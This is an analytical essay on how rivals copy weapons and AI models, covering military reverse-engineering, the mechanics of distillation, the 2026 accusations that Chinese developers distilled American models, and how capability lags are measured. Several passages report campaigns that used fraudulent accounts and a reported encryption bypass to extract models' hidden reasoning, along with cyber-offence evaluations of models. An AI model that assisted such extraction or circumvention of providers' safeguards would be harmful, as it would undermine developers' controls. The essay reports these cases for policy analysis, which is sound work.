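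China began work on a stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters, and it obtained the wreck of an F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. It also had Russian licences, Israeli advice and $22 billion to spend on engines between 2010 and 2015. Despite all this, the J-20 did not enter service until 2017, twelve years after the American F-22. Some of its features made it easier to detect, and its engines were too weak. An engine meant for it had exploded in a ground test in 2015.

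The engine problem has since eased. Army Recognition's *China's J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* describes pictures from January 2026 of a J-20 that appears to have the engines its designers originally wanted. 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* reports that the aircraft is now entering service with them, and that on paper they are more powerful than the F-22's. Nobody outside China knows how reliable the new engines are. An American analyst quoted by Peck (2026) in *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* says the reliability of the older engines limits how often J-20s can fly. If the new engines work, China will have matched the F-22's engines about 21 years after that aircraft entered service. That would support Gilli and Gilli's claim that copying complex weapons is slow, but it would also mean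 that complexity only delayed China.

Robert Farley, another political scientist, grants in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that the argument is strong for the most advanced systems. But he objects that many of the weapons people worry about, such as cruise and ballistic missiles, are much easier to master. The Shahed drone has since become a very good example of such a weapon.

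Farley also doubts that the two cases are comparable. According to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), he sees the Dreadnought as a new arrangement of mostly existing technologies. A rival can copy an arrangement by looking at it, but not a radar-absorbing material. This seems at least partly right, although Germany had to catch up in turbines and in the instruments that aim guns at long range.

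Some of the difference between Germany's three years and China's twenty may come from where the two countries started rather than from the complexity of the weapon. Germany was behind in battleships, but its steel and chemical industries were among the best in the world, and Gilli and Gilli credit them with much of its success. China in the 1990s was far poorer and had little experience beyond old Soviet aircraft designs. Gilli and Gilli answer a version of this objection by asking what it would cost the United States to copy its own F-22. Production ended in 2011, and six years later the Air Force found that restarting it would cost $10 billion. But part of that would go on replacing suppliers and equipment, so the figure doesn't measure lost knowledge alone.

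### What nobody wrote down

Fogbank, the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads, is a cleaner example. The United States made it in the 1980s, kept few records and let nearly all the experienced staff retire or leave. When it needed more, it repeatedly failed to make it. Gilli and Gilli estimate that recovering the process took ten years' work and more than $90 million. Los Alamos engineers later traced part of the trouble to modern cleaning methods, which had removed an impurity found in one of the original ingredients. The first producers couldn't have recorded that the material needed this impurity, because they didn't know it did.

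The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, concluded from the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of designers that tacit knowledge is also crucial to designing the bomb. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would, in an important though qualified sense, have been uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

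This is the best reason for doubting Schmachtenberger's view that inventions are permanent. MacKenzie and Spinardi don't claim that the knowledge would vanish. A country that had to reinvent the bomb would still know that it works, which the Manhattan Project's scientists didn't know when they started. But ten years of trial and error would give other countries time to notice. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) applies this argument to disarmament policy and includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

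An American experiment suggests that designing a nuclear weapon is not the hardest part of building one. In the 1960s, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* quotes the experiment's aim, which was to learn whether such people "could produce a credible weapon design". They did so in under three years, and the laboratory judged that their bomb would have worked. They had some help, since they could describe an experiment and get back a calculated result. More importantly, they never had to make plutonium or machine any parts.

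### Chips copied one for one

The Soviet Union copied American microchips as faithfully as it had copied the B-29, with much worse results. In the 1960s, according to the historian Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022), a Soviet official gave his engineers a smuggled Texas-made chip and told them to "copy it. One-for-one, without any deviations" (quoted in AI Under Heaven, a newsletter about Chinese AI).

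Miller argues that copying worked for nuclear weapons because each superpower needed only tens of thousands of them. American firms, however, were learning to make chips by the million, and the hard part was making them cheaply with few defects. This depended on very pure chemicals, precise machinery and constant small adjustments on the factory floor, none of which a spy could learn by examining a chip. By the time Soviet engineers could produce a given chip, American firms were also selling its successor.

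By the 1980s Soviet factories were producing copies of American chips about five years after the originals. At the pace of Moore's law, a chip that is five years behind has less than a fifth as many transistors as a current one. Even if the delay stays constant, the gap in transistor count widens every year, because both sides' counts keep doubling.

Miller concludes that by choosing to copy, the Soviet Union ensured it would stay in second place. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly worries that the same will happen to Chinese firms that train their AI models on the outputs of American ones. But the R-73 missile shows that copiers don't always stay second. Soviet missile engineers learned from the Sidewinder and then designed their own missiles, while the chip engineers had orders not to deviate from the designs they copied.

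### Money and habits

A group may understand a weapon perfectly and still not adopt it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that two things decide who adopts a military innovation, a view he calls adoption-capacity theory. One is its cost, taking into account whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The other is how much an armed force has to change its organisation to use it. Such change is hardest for old organisations that have a narrow idea of their job and little money for experiments.

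Rich countries adopt innovations that are expensive but fit existing habits, so the powerful stay powerful. If an innovation is cheap but disruptive, newcomers may do better than the established powers. Aircraft carriers are both expensive and disruptive, since a navy has to pay for the ships and learn a new way of fighting, and few navies have ever used them on a large scale.

Horowitz also applied the theory to suicide bombing, which costs little but is hard for established armed groups to fit into the way they already work. He found that younger groups were more likely to adopt it. Gilli and Gilli disputed this too. In an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists, the two sides argued about whether a group's size is a fair measure of its capacity to change, among other things. Horowitz said the theory gave no reason to expect size to matter.

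LUCAS fits the theory well. Horowitz helped lead the project at the Pentagon. The United States had the skill to build a small drone with a petrol engine, but he told the Journal that it was spending "zero dollars" on weapons of that kind. The choice of LUCAS, which was still a mock-up, over more finished systems caused a dispute inside the department. The first LUCAS attack on Iran came about three and a half years after the first Shahed attacks on Ukraine, and engineering probably accounted for little of that delay.

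### Why only nine states have nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than eighty years after Hiroshima, nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Nuclear weapons have spread much less than we would expect if rivals copied every weapon that gave an enemy an advantage.

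An atomic bomb is still hard to make. Michael Aaron Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives what he calls an incomplete list of requirements, including enriched uranium or plutonium, chemists, specialists in electronics, processing plants, and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. Scientists in later programmes knew that a bomb was possible, yet none of those programmes has been as quick as the American one, which took about three years from 1942. Britain needed almost six years from its decision in 1947, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. China needed nearly ten.

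The political scientist Jacques Hymans found that all seven countries that began serious nuclear bomb projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later succeeded, and they took about 17 years, even though the technology was older and the information easier to find. Hymans blames bad management. Many of the later projects belonged to dictators who bullied their scientists and changed the plans.

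Libya is an extreme example of failed copying. In the 1990s and early 2000s, it bought centrifuges for enriching uranium and a bomb design from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used what he had learned to help Pakistan build a bomb. Libya had few people who could make the equipment work, and much of it was still in crates when the country gave up the project in 2003.

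Difficulty is only part of the reason so few countries have copied nuclear weapons. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, cited estimates that 40 or more countries knew how to make them. Germany and Japan could almost certainly build them. Sweden and Switzerland explored building a bomb and stopped, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Many of these countries had an American promise of protection or no enemy that a bomb would help them deter. Nearly all countries without nuclear weapons have also promised not to build them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, and inspectors check that they comply. Some governments that tried anyway have faced sanctions, sabotage or air raids.

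Most of the states that did build the bomb were responding to a particular rival. The Soviet Union followed the United States, China wanted protection from both, India followed China, and Pakistan followed India. So Schmachtenberger's account fits pairs of enemies better than it fits the world as a whole. It also leaves out the option Japan and West Germany took, relying on an ally's weapons for protection instead of copying the enemy's.

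### What makes copying fast or slow

The delays in the main cases can be set side by side:

| Original and copy | Original in use | Copy in use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Dreadnought and Germany's Nassau | 1906 | 1909 | 3 years |
| B-29 and Tu-4 | 1944 | 1949 | 5 years |
| American and Soviet plutonium bombs (first tests) | 1945 | 1949 | 4 years |
| Sidewinder and K-13 | 1956 | about 1961 | about 5 years |
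| F-22 and J-20 | 2005 | 2017 | 12 years, or about 21 with the intended engines |
| Shahed-136 and LUCAS (first widely known use) | 2022 | 2026 | 3 to 4 years |

Rivals usually took three to five years to copy the weapons in the table, and the J-20 is the exception. The table makes copying look easier than it is because it can only include weapons that someone managed to copy.

Rivals can copy a weapon quickly when taking it apart shows how to make it and their factories already make something similar. This was true of the Shahed drone and largely true of the Sidewinder missile. Copying is slow when the secret is in the manufacturing, as with jet engines and chips. Help from the original maker makes a large difference. With Iranian instructions and kits, Russia was producing its own Shaheds within about a year. The copier also has to want the weapon enough to pay for it and change its habits.

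A delay matters more when the original is improving quickly. If a copy takes C years and the leader brings out a new generation every G years, a follower that only copies will stay roughly C/G generations behind. The Soviet Union took five years to copy chips that advanced a generation every two years, so it stayed two and a half generations behind. China took about four times as long to match the F-22's engines, but the United States has yet to put the F-22's successor into service, so China's copy may turn out to be more useful than the Soviet chips were.

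Schmachtenberger's argument may hold even if followers never catch up. A country needs something about as good as the F-22 to win an air war against it, but it could destroy a city with a bomb like the one the Soviet Union copied in 1949. The difficulty of copying the newest weapons can protect a leader's advantage for decades, but it does very little to limit the damage rivals could cause with old ones.

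## How do AI developers copy one another?

A rival can copy an AI model by asking it questions and training another model on the answers. Developers call this distillation, and they call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Distillation is easier to start than copying a captured missile, which requires engineers to work out how its makers built it. AI companies sell access to their models, so anyone with an account can ask the questions.

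Distillation is ordinary practice. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, gave this example in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). The dispute is over developers who distil somebody else's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, both restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

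### From questions to training data

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer wants its model to get better at algebra:

1. It chooses the skill and gathers 10,000 algebra problems whose answers it knows.
2. It asks the stronger model to solve each problem four times and show its working, which yields 40,000 solutions.
3. It filters them. A program throws away solutions with a wrong final answer, then near-duplicates and muddled ones. Perhaps 15,000 remain.
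4. It trains its own model on those.

In the last step, the developer relies on the way language models write. They produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and give every possible next token a probability. Training on a solution means adjusting the student's weights so that each token of the solution becomes more probable, given the problem and the tokens before it. Developers measure how far the student still has to go with a number called the loss:

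L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability that the student gives to the first token of the solution, p₂ to the second, and so on. If a solution has four tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, its chance of writing that solution unaided is the product, 3.6%, and the loss is 3.32. If training raises the probabilities to 0.8, 0.6, 0.95 and 0.7, the chance rises to about 32% and the loss falls to 1.14. After training on thousands of solutions, the student also becomes more likely to take similar steps on problems it wasn't trained on.

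For a November 2026 investigation, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with a cheaper OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

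A model's reasoning is usually more useful to a copier than its final answer, because it gives the copier's own model steps to imitate. Models such as o1 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and their developers generally hide these or show only a summary. Many of the accusations of 2026 are about attempts to obtain the hidden reasoning.

### The stronger model as examiner

A copier can also use the stronger model as a grader in reinforcement learning, where the student attempts a task several times, something scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more probable. A simple program can score a sum but not an essay, so the copier has the stronger model score the essay against a list of criteria. If four attempts score 3, 8, 5 and 8, the average is 6, so training makes the two above the average more probable and the two below it less probable. Anthropic's *Detecting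 and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developer DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader.

Reinforcement learning also needs tens of thousands of tasks, each with a way to check the result, and the stronger model can write those too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests. Once a developer has programming problems with tests, its own model can practise on them without further help from the stronger model.

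These two uses make it harder to say how good a copy can get. A student that imitates solutions will probably not do much better than the model that wrote them, but one that practises against tests may find solutions its teacher would have missed.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the companies gained access through resellers and false accounts. According to Anthropic, they mainly wanted to copy Claude's skill at programming, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks.

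Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company can start copying a rival's model almost as soon as it goes on sale, whereas Tupolev had to wait for bombers to make emergency landings.

Anthropic made the attributions itself, based on internet addresses, account details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases what other companies had seen. It has a commercial interest, since the companies it accuses sell cheaper rivals to Claude. In the same post, Anthropic argues for American limits on chip sales to China. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at RAND, suggested that Anthropic might have gone public to strengthen the case against such sales, according to TechInformed.

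OpenAI made a complaint similar to Anthropic's that month, in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives that accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google says it recognised this attempt as it happened. It did not single out China, and said that such attempts came from companies and researchers all over the world.

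In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers and gave much larger numbers for some of them:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026 |
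| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total given |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April 2026 |
| SenseTime | not accused | no total given |

The totals cover different periods, so they can't be ranked fairly. In an earlier letter to American lawmakers, Anthropic put Alibaba's share at 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June, Lawfare reports. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two figures can't be added.

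Anthropic also claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept exchanges for training. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. If so, a developer can distil a model from conversations that other people have already paid for.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made the broadest accusation, also in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, says the Chinese government probably knew, and calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

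Some details don't fit. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. They also say that the models Moonshot distilled include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

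OpenAI made a new accusation on 30 September, saying that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It counted 16,000 suspicious requests from over 4,000 users at the campaign's peak on 24 and 25 July. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI wasn't sure that a single group was responsible and said the attempts had not necessarily worked. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. The peak also came too late to help with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was released on 16 July, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*.

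In late October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on answers from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model, to train their latest releases. Its sources were anonymous, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that nobody has published technical records confirming the story.

### The replies from China

When TechInformed covered Anthropic's February accusations, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to them. In July, Moonshot denied that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation.

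Chinese officials have mostly defended distillation instead of denying that companies use it. At meetings in Chengdu in July, they told American officials that it was standard in AI development. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft through distillation but made no firm commitments, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. On 1 August, an article in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, presented distillation as a way to keep AI open to the world, AI Under Heaven reports. By September, China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to hold back its models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

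The Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed are useful because they are evidence that doesn't come from American companies. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, then scoring it and training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem, then training a smaller model on the plans. In government documents, officials encourage distillation as a way to get cheap AI into factories, but do not tell companies to distil American models.

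Chinese developers almost certainly train on American models' answers. The papers don't show that the companies ran secret campaigns with millions of exchanges, so the public still has to rely on the accusers for that claim.

It is also unclear whether such campaigns break the law. Distillation is not illegal, according to The Straits Times, though it may breach a company's terms of service. The usual alternative is a claim of trade secret theft, but LawAI argues that a model's ordinary answers are hard to call secret because anyone with an account can get them. The claim would be stronger if a copier had obtained the model's hidden reasoning. Some Chinese developers have asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

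### How much does distillation contribute?

A US official told Reuters that the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also mattered.

Toner is closer to the second view. She told the senators that distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the main factor, and that public information isn't enough to tell how much it helps. Distillation can speed up or replace some phases of training, mostly by supplying data, but the copier still needs its own capable model to train, as well as chips and engineers.

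In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman want sanctions on the companies involved, so they have no reason to play down the problem, but they too call the size of the effect "unclear and disputed". A model trained on another model's answers does not always improve, because those answers can interact unpredictably with the rest of its training. Wildeford and Bearman also warn that this kind of training, called distillation, can make China look more self-sufficient than it is, and they compare the risk to the Cold War missile gap.

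Experiments show that distillation can work very well on a narrow skill. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 59,000 questions, most of them mathematical, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on just 1,000 of these examples, chosen for quality, difficulty and variety. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 27% to 50%. Training on all 59,000 examples instead gave a score of 53%, one more correct answer on the 30-question test. Training on 1,000 examples picked at random gave only 37%.

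The number of exchanges is therefore a poor guide to how much a copier gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have been worth more than MiniMax's 13 million if DeepSeek chose better questions. But the experiment also depended on starting with a capable model. Qwen had probably learned most of the mathematics already, and the 1,000 examples trained it to work through a problem at length.

DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning in its report on R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 47% on a math competition after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 73% when it was instead trained on material DeepSeek had produced with R1. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the cheaper and better way to improve a small model, but that surpassing the best existing models may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement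 learning.

R1 is hard to explain by copying alone. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly for correct final answers and giving it no examples of reasoning to imitate. Its score on the competition rose from 16% to 71%. OpenAI was hiding o1's reasoning at the time, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. DeepSeek has acknowledged that the web pages it used to train the underlying model contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not include those answers on purpose.

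Chinese developers have done other original work, much of it on efficiency. A language model stores data about the text it has already processed, and in long conversations this data takes up a lot of memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, introduced in 2024, compresses this data. DeepSeek reported that its new model needed 93% less memory for it than its previous model. DeepSeek also introduced the practice of scoring each attempt against the average of its group, as in the example with the four essays, and developers outside China have adopted it.

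The timing is another reason for doubt. SCSP's *China’s Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American think tank that wants action against distillation, shows Chinese developers catching up fastest between September 2023 and January 2025, but most of the traffic Anthropic has counted dates from 2026. Earlier copying may have gone unnoticed. But SCSP itself cautions that test scores can't separate what Chinese developers achieved on their own from what they gained by distillation.

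### Why ByteDance banned it

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has decided against distilling its rivals' models. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told an all-hands meeting of Seed, its AI division, to stop distilling any models from outside the company. Seed already had a rule from 2023 against distilling models whose weights are not public. Before that rule, it had distilled OpenAI's products.

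Zhang's reason, as paraphrased by the Chinese news outlet LatePost and quoted by AI Under Heaven, was that distillation only reproduces what Claude can already do, so a company that relies on it can keep closing the gap but "it will be difficult to truly surpass". The Information gave a different reason, to avoid angering the White House. US officials have threatened distillers with sanctions, so both reasons may be true.

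Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it moved from imitation to originality. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who distilled o1 similarly warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Soviet chip makers ended up in much the same position.

Zhang's argument is strongest against a company that only distils. A company could also use distillation to save a few months and a lot of money, then spend both on its own research. Soviet missile engineers did something like this with the Sidewinder. But competition between Chinese developers leaves them little time for their own research. A former ByteDance researcher said that some had distilled Claude "just to be fast" instead of building their own infrastructure.

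### Papers, published weights, people and theft

Developers do much of their copying from published research, which requires no access to a rival's model. Nearly every large language model uses the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. More recently, the American researcher Keller Jordan and his collaborators published Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's weights during training. Within months, Moonshot published a way to use Muon on much larger models and reported that it needed only about half the usual computing.

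Sometimes rivals can learn what to work on just by seeing a product. AI Under Heaven cites a source who said DeepSeek was considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design before ChatGPT came out in 2022. The source thought that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars.

An open-weight release gives rivals much more than a paper does, because they get the finished model, and the developer can't take it back. It also makes distillation easier, because rivals can take the open model and train it on another model's output. In the s1 experiment, researchers based mainly in America trained a Chinese open-weight model on the output of an American closed one. DeepSeek similarly distilled R1 into both Qwen and Meta's Llama models.

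Groups outside the original rivalry can also use the weights. Russian military developers have adapted Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese open-weight models for intelligence work in Ukraine, according to a 2026 analysis that Wildeford and Bearman cite. Sanctions had made it hard for Russia to develop leading models of its own.

Researchers who change jobs bring knowledge that published papers leave out. Toner points out that a valuable secret about training may fit into a single sentence, and that researchers often carry such secrets in their heads between companies and countries. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Wu Yonghui joined ByteDance in 2025 to lead research at Seed, after about 17 years at Google. Researchers who move also bring tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running, and a rival couldn't get much of that from distillation or a stolen document.

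Stealing a model's weights would be the most complete form of copying. A leading model's weights probably fill several terabytes, which makes them awkward but not impossible to smuggle out. The thief would gain all of the model's abilities without needing the expert team, the months of research or the money to train it.

Leaks have already happened on a smaller scale. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Toner describes thefts of other secrets. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 an American court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential information, much of it about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data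 to leading American developers.

Stolen weights would also go out of date. They would give a rival the current model and a very good base for further training, but not the data and methods used to make it. To build the next model, the rival would still need researchers who knew how and enough chips to train it.

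## How far behind are the followers in AI, and what does a lag mean when growth is exponential?

During 2026, evaluators estimated that the best Chinese AI models were roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones. These figures are calendar lags, the time since the leader's best model was as capable as the follower's is now. A calendar lag differs from the capability gap, which is how much better the leader's model is today, and from the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped improving.

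### Measuring the lag

An evaluator measures calendar lag by giving many models the same tests and finding when the leader first reached the follower's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as D − T, where D is the release date of the follower's model and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as well.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first American model to do at least as well was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025 and scored 153.5. Measuring from that release gives a lag of five months. But the previous American best, which Kimi K2.6 did pass, was GPT-5's 150.0 from August 2025, and measuring from there gives a lag of more than eight months. The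 best score rises in jumps, so a follower whose score falls between two records doesn't have one obviously correct lag.

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, between January and May 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found a gap of three months, or about seven points. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap is also a rough measure of how far China trails the United States. Direct comparisons of the two countries show a somewhat longer lag. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests, and the newsletter ChinaTalk puts them six to seven months behind.

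The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag, about eight months, when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. CAISI (2026) treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty d, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

CAISI found the values of θ that best fit the results and converted them to a scale on which 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 13, so GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving. CAISI then drew trend lines through the best American and Chinese models and measured the time between the lines.

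In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. It covered only hacking. AISI tested models on 70 short, single-skill tasks and on simulated company networks that they had to break into by themselves. One of the network attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did as well as frontier models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the 32-step attack it only got as far as one from almost seven months earlier.

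| Evaluator | What was tested | Follower | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, including hacking and mathematics | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Another general index, from Artificial Analysis | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
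| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. GLM-5.2 appears twice, and its lag ranges from 3.4 to almost 7 months depending on the test.

### "Erased", "nine months" and "3 percent"

News reports have described the gap less consistently. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) came out the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. According to the testing company Arena, Kimi K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites.

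A week later, the British and American government institutes UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, the best American models ran code of their own choosing in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. The institutes did not estimate the lag in months, but their results make it unlikely that the American lead had disappeared. Two months after its release, Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth in Artificial Analysis' ranking because other companies had released newer models, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

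In late November, by contrast, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. This is a projection, and the article names no evaluator for it. It starts from an estimate of three to six months for open-weight models, reportedly given in September by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. It then assumes that new limits on chips and distillation will add to that lag. The article also describes Epoch's six to seven months as a gap in "intelligence", although Epoch was measuring hacking ability.

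China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had fallen to around 3%, the lowest on record. Percentages like this don't translate into a lag in months. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 was about 4% below GPT-5.5. Epoch could add 1,000 points to every score without changing what the index measures, and the same two models would then be less than 1% apart.

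### What the tests miss

Developers can prepare for public tests. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI, which had committed to a list of tests in advance, found that V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6, then about two months old, on all three mathematics competitions on its list. But on a private test of translating code between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a set of reasoning puzzles, most of which outsiders haven't seen, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

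*How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, similarly found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Private tests can overstate it. Testers may run an open-weight model through an outside hosting company to keep their questions secret, and if the company runs it badly, the model looks weaker than it is.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to reducing the gap to a single number, because a single number doesn't show which abilities the follower has matched. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found support for this in rankings based on users' preferences, where the top has become more crowded but developers have kept their different strengths.

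Tests of public models also say nothing about models that a company has finished but not released. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April. A Chinese company finishes an equally good model in September and releases it in October. The public lag is six months, but the real lag, from finished model to finished model, is eight. In general:

real lag = public lag + months the leader held its model back − months the follower held its own back

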